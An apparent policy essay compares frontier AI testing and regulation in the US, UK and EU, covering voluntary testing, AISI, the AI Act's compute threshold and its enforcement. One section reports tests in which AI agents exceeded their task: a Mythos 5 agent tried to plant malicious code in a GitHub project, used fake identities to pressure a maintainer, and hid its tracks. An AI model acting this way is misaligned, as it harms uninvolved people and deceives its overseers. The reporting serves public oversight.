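There is a reasonable case for asking companies to hand over models for testing instead of ordering them to. Trump could start the scheme in 60 days, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has been in committee since September 2025. The government needs developers' help to test a model properly because they know how to get the best performance out of it, and a company that takes part unwillingly can be unhelpful in many lawful ways. Developers also gain from closer contact with the NSA, which knows more about hacking than they do. The largest companies came to the White House in August, and most of them signed the accord in September. This is better evidence for the voluntary approach than its critics tend to admit, although attending a meeting is a much smaller commitment than handing over a model.

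According to the Congressional Research Service, the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The first gap is probably smaller than it sounds for the big American companies and larger for everyone else. A developer that wants government contracts has good reasons to join, but a Chinese developer is very unlikely to lend an unreleased model to the NSA, even though Americans can download Chinese models once they are public. The scheme also relies on each company's own assessment of its model. If staff don't realise how good the model is at hacking, they have no reason to ask the agencies for a determination.

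The second gap already exists, at least for biology, because the order limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service places this in a longer shift from the safety concerns of Biden's order, such as whether a model's behaviour reflects human values, to security concerns, such as protecting AI from attack. The accord partly fills the gap, but through auditors who report to the companies.

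The third is harder to judge. Thirty days may be plenty for running a fixed set of hacking tests, but it is a much tighter limit if testers have to build new tools around a model to see what it can do. People also often discover a model's abilities months after its release. Earlier voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI handled this better because they gave the government's testers access both before and after public release. But those agreements had weaknesses, according to the Congressional Research Service, because they covered only those two companies and didn't provide for publishing the results.

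The briefing also warns that if the government collects sensitive details of the most capable models and a list of unrepaired software flaws, it creates a very attractive target for spies. A mandatory scheme would carry the same risk. Trump's order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse meant to coordinate the repairs.

Critics disagree about whether the scheme is voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it is "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "continuing fiction" of voluntarism and a win for the military-industrial complex. He worries that an open-ended order gives officials more ways to pressure companies, including over their models' output. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes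 both critics.

The disagreement depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The Congressional Research Service's briefing mentions, in one sentence near the end, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model that had shown advanced cyber capabilities. The sentence doesn't identify the model, the date or the legal power the government used. But if the government could require a suspension, it already had some means of stopping a model, whatever the June order provides. The licensing clause doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what officials may do under its own section.

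A developer might give the government early access because officials who have had a month with a model are less likely to be alarmed by it later. Or it might withhold access, reasoning that the surest way to get a suspension order is to show the NSA how well its model hacks. Which reasoning prevails probably depends on how the government treats the first few companies that come forward. Because the framework is private and the threshold is classified, other developers will hear about that treatment mainly through rumour.

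Thierer and Sanders could both be right. The public has no assurance that anyone has tested a dangerous model, and a company that declines can't be sure the government will leave it alone. Even a lenient published rule would help with both problems. Biden's reporting duty was lenient, but a company could tell from its own training records whether it applied. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing of certain models before release. If Congress required testing, it would have to decide whether a developer can owe a legal duty triggered by a classified threshold.

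## The United Kingdom: frontier AI and voluntary testing

Like the United States, the British government tests advanced AI models by agreement with their developers, but its definition of those models is public. The arrangement dates from late 2023, two years after an unusually direct official statement about AGI.

### What one sentence led to

In September 2021 the government published its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan mostly about investment, skills and adoption. In a passage on safety, the government said it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring. "Non-aligned" means pursuing goals people did not intend.

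Only officials had to act on the sentence, not developers. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, had to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, which also covered whether the government had enough technical expertise of its own.

It is hard to trace any larger effect to the sentence. The government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation left the subject to existing regulators, who would apply broad principles without a new law. A month later, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. ChatGPT had been out for five months by then and is a much likelier cause of the funding than the sentence. Perhaps the sentence made it easier for civil servants to raise the subject once ministers were interested. In any case, the government stopped talking about AGI and started talking about "frontier AI".

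### A definition without a number

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and at least equal "today's most advanced models". The government published it on 27 October, days before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

Applying this definition requires identifying the best models of the day and comparing the model in question with them. Suppose a company releases a model in January that matches the best, so it counts as frontier AI. If two competitors release much better models in June, the January model no longer counts as frontier AI, even though it has not changed.

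The definition is relative to the most advanced models, so it moves whenever anyone releases a better one and never needs updating. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations gets weaker as developers learn to get more ability from each operation, and legislators then have to revise it.

This definition suits a testing team with limited staff, which wants to spend its time on models whose abilities nobody has seen before. It would work much less well as the basis for a legal duty. A developer couldn't tell from its own records whether it was covered, since the answer depends on what competitors have released and could change from one day to the next. A model also doesn't become safer when competitors overtake it. If it could help an amateur make a virus in January, it can still do so in July, when more people will know how to get that help from it.

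Read strictly, the definition is also too narrow. It excludes the second-best model in the world because that model doesn't match the best one, which can't have been the intent. Biden's security memorandum avoided this problem by using the word "near". The definition also doesn't settle whether a model that leads in programming but trails in everything else matches the most advanced models.

The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day of publication, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its rivals in October 2023, which a great many cheap models now exceed. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, the category stays small. The government must have intended the second reading, because it wrote the document for "a very small number of AI organisations". But a drafter who copied the sentence into an act would have to specify which day applies.

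The UK's definition of frontier AI caused no trouble in 2023 because no duties depended on it. The government called its list of safety practices a "potential menu" and added that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". The menu has nine items, including testing by outsiders, protecting model weights from theft and reporting vulnerabilities. One of the more demanding suggestions is that a company set risk thresholds in advance, tell the government when a model reaches one, and tell it again before release. The thresholds should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed them. This would also be a good standard for deciding which models a rule covers, but the government's own definition of frontier AI would not meet it.

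### Who promised what at Bletchley and Seoul

The definition spread quickly through the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The promises from the two summits are easy to confuse because some came from governments and others from companies.

| Promise | Who made it | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To identify shared risks, develop their own policies and cooperate on research |
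| Testing agreement at the Bletchley summit (2023) | Several AI companies | To let governments evaluate their models |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | To work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds and hold back any model whose risks they can't keep below them |

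The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI almost as the menu does, but adds narrow systems that could cause harm. A model that only designs proteins could therefore be frontier AI, as it could under the World Internet Conference's definition three years later. In Seoul the companies left out narrow systems and the word "today's", so their promise covers fewer kinds of system than the governments' declaration, although the companies are the ones who can change how a model is built.

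The companies' commitments are the most specific of the four. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. They were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. The twelve include G42 of the UAE but not the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Emirati model Falcon and also signed in Seoul.

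When METR first compared these policies, in August 2024, every one it studied used capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to copy itself without human help. These thresholds do not change when a competitor releases a better model. A company might therefore sign up because its models are at the frontier, which depends on how they compare with others, but have to take precautions based on what a model can do. This combination is sensible because it avoids the worst fault of the British definition, and it is odd that no British official text requires it.

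### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government. It grew out of the taskforce in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. Its team is one of the largest of its kind in the world.

AISI cannot compel anyone to provide a model. It depends on developers' consent, starting with the companies that agreed at Bletchley to government evaluations. The trade association techUK (2024) also describes this agreement. Consent can give AISI considerable access. As a trusted testing partner, it can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and see what the underlying model can do.

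The relative definition matters most when AISI chooses which models to evaluate. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, explains that AISI picks systems likely to match or surpass the best in general ability, using training compute as a rough guide. The paper acknowledges that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

AISI then tests in tiers. Automated tests come first and take one or two weeks, including checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. After a big jump in ability, AISI brings in outside specialists and may compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which can take several more weeks. Running all three tiers in succession could easily take longer than the 30 days in Trump's June order.

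If AISI finds a problem, it can tell the developer, which may then improve its safeguards. It can also inform ministers and other governments, or publish its findings. It has no power to delay a release, attach conditions to it or fine anyone. AISI also considers the science too young to certify that a system is safe, so its testers can report only which abilities they tested for, how they tested for them, and whether they found them.

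### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's own tests between 25 and 28 July. Staff were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent tries to break in and find a protected piece of data. They ran seven models 122 times, with the developers' filters turned off and internet access allowed, so that the agents would have the tools a human attacker has. The unauthorised actions occurred in ten of those runs.

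Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent strayed in roughly one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These rates don't predict how the models behave for ordinary customers, who get them with the filters on.

A single Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the 19 actions in a sustained attempt to slip malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents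 found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI's own published account describes a server that held attack code on the public internet, though the setup did not work.

AISI's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, which came from general monitoring. Nobody had built a system to watch the tests as they ran. AISI blames itself for that and for allowing internet access by default. It also found that mistakes in some prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. That explains part of the behaviour, but in some runs the agent misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI can't yet tell when, or whether, the agent understood that the people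 were real.

Critics of state testing could fairly say that the test itself created the danger, but the same thing had happened to OpenAI a few weeks earlier, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Testers have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, whether they get access to it through a law or a private agreement.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, told GitHub and the others affected, and announced that METR would review the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. These changes, along with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, allowed it to resume most of its work. Three weeks later AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

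The pause lasted about two months, and developers did not have to wait for it to end. Midway through, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president thought might qualify as AGI. AISI could switch off its own access to the most capable models but not anyone else's.

### Growth deals and a missing bill

While AISI tested models, other parts of the government were trying to attract the companies that make them. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, contains 50 recommendations, and ministers took up all of them. Like the Gulf strategies, it emphasises computing and adoption. The government is to expand public research computing twentyfold by 2030, set up zones where data centres can get power and planning permission quickly, and spread AI through public services. Clifford also recommended continued support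 for AISI, but he proposed no testing commitments for developers.

The government then signed memoranda of understanding with individual companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. They deal mainly with using AI in public services and, in OpenAI's case, with possible investment in British data centres. The OpenAI memorandum also provides for sharing more technical information with AISI. Neither memorandum is legally binding. They also put the government in an awkward position, since it hopes for investment from a company whose next model it may have to criticise.

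The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That July, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its programme for Parliament, that it would seek appropriate legislation. As of early December 2026, it has not introduced such a bill. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI.

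The UK does not look close to requiring independent testing of frontier AI by law. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected such a law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He told the BBC that it could cut Britain off from the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, notes that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

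But ministers have considered narrower powers. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The same week, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government was looking at ways to restrict access to AI that seriously threatens national security. A British "kill switch" would stop British customers from using a foreign model, but criminals abroad could still use the model against them.

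The closest thing to a binding rule is an amendment, tabled by the government on 19 October, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation after a consultation. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as a much wider power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse.

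If Smith is right, the clause could bring a developer into scope as a critical supplier when an energy company or data centre relies on its model. This "context of use" route does not depend on whether the model is frontier AI as the government defines it. The clause might therefore cover the developer of a modest model that helps to balance the electricity grid, but not the developer of the most capable model in the world if no critical service used it.

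This patchwork exists partly because ministers disagree. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that can't settle how far rules should go or which risks they should address. AISI has stayed out of the argument. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, offers to help the industry develop practices that might later become formal standards, and says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

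### Would compulsion make the tests worse?

Those who want to keep testing voluntary usually worry that, if it became mandatory, either Britain would lose access to the models as a customer, which is Reynolds's concern, or the tests would get worse. These two worries need separate answers.

Smith cites GovAI figures showing that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU's extra four percentage points are a rough guide to the effect of heavier rules, probably including data protection and competition law as well as the AI Act. That is a real loss of access, though far from exclusion, and it might still do serious harm in software security. Smith mentions a serious flaw in PHP, a language behind a large share of the world's websites,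 that was found with OpenAI's tools. Getting such tools a month late would delay a country's software repairs by the same amount.

Mandatory testing could lower the quality of the tests. A law can make a company hand over a model, but testers also need a version without filters, advice on how to get the best performance out of it, and engineers who can help when something breaks. A company that wants AISI's findings has reason to supply all of this. One that is obeying an order can send the minimum, late and through its lawyers, and will be wary of sharing anything a regulator might use against it. Under a voluntary system, testers can also change their methods as fast as the models change, whereas tests set by statute could be out of date before anyone ran them. The committee accepts much of this argument, since it credits AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and skilled staff and wants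 to protect both.

The committee replies that when a company has something to lose, cooperation does not ensure that AISI sees a model before release, that anyone reports an incident, or that anything happens when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. Developers with embarrassing models are the most likely to stay away, and those are the models AISI most needs to see. Reynolds's own argument supports the committee's objection, because if companies would leave the British market to avoid a compulsory test, they might well withdraw from a voluntary one that was going badly.

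The reply seems right about access and the power to stop a release, but it does not show that compulsion would produce better tests. Still, a law could work alongside cooperation. Bank supervisors learn much of what they know from ordinary conversations with banks, which go better because both sides know the supervisors can demand documents. AISI could keep its voluntary arrangements and rely on minimum legal requirements when cooperation failed.

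A British law would have limited reach abroad. Reynolds and the committee both point out that most leading developers are in the United States and China. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, Britain cannot recall them. Reynolds treats this limited reach as a reason not to legislate alone. The committee wants domestic law in the short term and is also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can secure when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

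A modest bill could cover only what the committee says goodwill can't guarantee: access to models before release, incident reports, and a power to step in when AISI and a company disagree. Its drafters would still have to decide who owes these duties, and the 2023 definition would not help much. They would need to add how far below the best model another model can fall and still be covered, and the date for comparing them. They would also need to keep a model covered after its competitors overtake it.

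## The European Union: a compute threshold that triggers duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, a comparison British officials also use. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

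### From a versatile model to "systemic risk"

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that places a model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers even if they are based outside the EU, as most leading developers are.

| Step | Article | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The model is general-purpose | 3(63) | Provider, using the definition |
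| The law presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations | 51 | Provider, using its own estimate |
| Notification and rebuttal | 52 | Provider notifies and may object; Commission decides |
| Designation of other models | 51 and 52 | Commission |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 55 | Provider |
| Access to the model, corrective measures, recall | 92 and 93 | Commission |
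| Fine | 101 | Commission |

A general-purpose model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently and be suitable for building into many products. The definition doesn't mention human ability. A chatbot that is competent at a hundred tasks qualifies, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster is too narrow. The Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the provision, *Article 51*, also shows an exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon rely on that exception.

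"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission supplied a rough compute threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model that exceeds this threshold but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech, a narrow task.

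Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have fairly light obligations, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the European market or society.

In its 2024 questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission says that the category should contain the most advanced models at any given time and any others with an equivalent impact. The 10^25 threshold does not change automatically as models advance, but the Commission can amend it without a new act of parliament.

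A company that expects a model's training to need 4.8 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The notice could be due well before the model is finished. Pinsent Masons explains that legislators intended this, reasoning that companies plan and pay for large training runs in advance and so should know when a model will pass the threshold.

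The company can also contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The company bears the burden of proof. If it notifies the Commission before training, it has no finished model to test and can only forecast those capabilities, so a rebuttal will probably be convincing only near the end of training.

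If a company fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

### Six operations per parameter per token

A developer needs to estimate a model's training compute to know whether it reaches the threshold. For models like those behind chatbots, machine learning researchers commonly approximate this using only the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes during training.

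When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, at about twice the cost. That adds four more operations, so the total is six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens, this gives

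6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25,

which is nearly five times the threshold.

The word "active" matters because many recent models divide their parameters into specialised groups and use only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

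The rule also leaves out some computing, most importantly whatever is done after the main training run. Under the preamble to the Act, all the computing that a developer uses to improve a model before release counts, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. For example, a smaller model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^24 operations in its main run, which is below the threshold. If the developer then has the model write 12 trillion tokens of practice answers and trains it on them, writing the answers takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, since there is no backward step, and training on them takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The total is 1.08 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, so a company that counted only the main run would wrongly think it had no duty to notify.

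The formula also omits some of the model's arithmetic, especially the part that grows when the model processes very long documents. A model trained on a larger model's answers can gain much of that model's ability, but the formula doesn't count the computing used to build the larger one. Computing used after release isn't treated as training, even though many models now do much better on hard problems when they can spend longer on each answer.

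A company can check its compute estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity that the run used. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of capacity, would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations.

A model's training compute is harder to check for anyone other than its developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, including those about compute. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims. The Commission can now demand a model's weights, which would show how many parameters the model has, but it would need training records to find out how many tokens the company trained it on.

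### Four duties and a fine

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four main duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

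The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model. It can order changes and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In Schwab and colleagues' sample of twenty jurisdictions, the EU is the only one with a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

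This part of the Act has almost all the elements of the repaired clause in the first section: a definition, an addressee, specific actions, a regulator and a penalty. However, it doesn't set a pass mark, and a company can release a model without the Commission's approval as long as it has notified the Commission of it and is meeting its other duties. The Commission has to find a fault before it can act. The Act also doesn't specify which tests a company should run or how much risk is too much.

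### The Code of Practice and loss of control

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a signatory has to write a safety framework, set levels of risk that it will not accept, test its models against them and send the AI Office a report before release.

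Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It could happen if a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists changes to its goals. The European Commission's introduction to the guidelines also lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

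Britain's 2021 strategy and the essay in *Qiushi* raised similar dangers but created no duties for developers. In the EU, a developer has to assess such dangers when its model is above a compute threshold. Nobody has to decide whether the model is AGI, a term the Act doesn't use.

The Code also makes incident reporting more specific. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights protections, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is unclear whether breaking into a company's servers qualifies. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

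Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that don't sign can show that they comply by other adequate means. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Meta must still comply with the Act and make its own case to the AI Office, which will probably compare its methods with the Code anyway.

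Signing a code also gives a company only limited protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, explains that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the AI Office can take action against a signatory whose tests turn out to be poor.

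The Code may also influence what companies do outside Europe. They can limit extra paperwork to the markets where it is required, but Schwab and colleagues also report the argument that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. That argument seems strong for this Code, because a signatory that makes a model harder to steal, or trains it to refuse requests for help with weapons, is unlikely to undo that work for American customers.

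### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's new powers are much stronger than those of Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on consent. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as a company's own employees have, including to the source code and weights. The company may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging so that it can't see which tests officials run. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

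On 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk about their four safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, found the Office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

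OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI intrusion from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Reporting depends heavily on how a serious incident is defined, because a company that doesn't think it had one has no reason to report it.

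In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October and asked for more information in November. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

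As of 6 December, the Commission had only asked questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

An investigation would have to deal with the research exception. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during tests. The definition seems to exclude a model that was never on the market and that the company was only testing. The Commission's argument is that the duty to assess risks covers a model's development as well as its sale. Its guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the main training run, so a company that intends to sell a model can't ignore what happens before release. That reading makes better sense of the duty, because some of the worst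 risks arise before release. It is weakest for a model that the company never sells, and I don't expect a court to find the question easy.

The dates may also help the companies, because the duties applied in July 2026 but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August. European law generally doesn't allow a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it based a fine on failures that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that the company never corrected.

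The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to examine a few models closely, but not to check every provider's claims. The July amendment requires adequate resources for the AI Office but doesn't change the EU's normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any money.

The same amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10^25 threshold and the four safety duties unchanged. It has nevertheless given the impression that Europe is retreating from regulation, and it did postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and border control. These rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has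 been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this postponement the amendment's most important practical change.

They strengthened supervision in one respect by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, so it can supervise both GPT models and ChatGPT. For those systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate.

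### Gigafactories and the other strategy

While the AI Office prepares its cases, the rest of the Commission is trying to get Europe to build and use more AI. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposes up to five "gigafactories" (computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each) and a €20 billion fund to attract investors. The Apply AI Strategy, published that October, directs about €1 billion towards AI adoption in industries such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing. It encourages organisations to consider AI first when solving problems, and includes a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together.

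In these programmes "frontier" describes an ambition to compete with the best foreign models, and no grant depends on whether a model matches human ability. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen came closer to discussing AGI in a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, when she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. The speech created no duties, and the gigafactories would be just as useful for building a better translation model.

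The investment documents mention the AI Act mainly as a set of rules that companies need help with. The action plan, for example, promised a service desk to answer their questions. The documents treat compliance as a burden to minimize and include little about the purpose of the safety duties. Like some of the Chinese and Gulf agencies, the AI Office works on both innovation and enforcement.

The two policies will overlap in the gigafactories, whether or not the documents connect them. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about three days, so the four safety duties would apply to almost any large general-purpose model that a company trained there for sale. The model's provider would be responsible for meeting them, not the gigafactory's operator. The Act doesn't require operators to tell the AI Office which customers have rented enough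 chips to pass the threshold, though this would be a useful check on the customers' own declarations.

### Is compute a poor measure of danger?

Pinsent Masons uses DeepSeek to show how gains in efficiency weaken the European threshold. DeepSeek's R1 model, which alarmed investors in American AI firms in January 2025, was built on DeepSeek-V3, whose main training run used about a third of the threshold's 10^25 operations. The threshold can also be too strict, because a model that exceeded it in 2023 may be unremarkable now but is still covered.

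The Act's defenders can reply that the threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. Using 10^25 operations brings no fine, but the company must then run tests meant to measure the model's danger. For that first step, a figure that a company can estimate before training is more useful than a capability test. Wrongly including a harmless large model also does fairly little harm, since the company can have the classification removed if its rebuttal succeeds.

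Mistakes in the other direction are more serious, but the Commission can correct them by designating models itself. An annex to the Act lists the factors it should consider, including a model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A model like R1 could qualify on its benchmark results and number of users, and its provider would then have the same four duties as the provider of a model five times over the threshold. Publishing the weights would not exempt the provider.

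Designation is a good answer to the complaint that efficient models escape the compute threshold, but it works more slowly. It relies on evidence such as benchmark results and user numbers, which are available only after a model is built, and usually only after it is on sale. The Commission also has to notice the model, which is hard for a small evaluation unit, even with help from the scientific panel.

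Designation works less well for models that are dangerous in only one way. It requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and most of the criteria measure size, breadth and reach. A mediocre general-purpose model that excelled at virology and had a few hundred users would score badly on nearly all of them. The Commission would have to argue that the model's potential impact was enough, and the provider could challenge that in court. A model that only designs proteins wouldn't be general-purpose, so the Commission couldn't designate it. The EU could add a separate threshold for such models, as Biden's order did, but the Commission can't do this by adjusting the number in the Act, because the definition of a general-purpose model would still exclude them.

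## Compute thresholds in South Korea, California and New York

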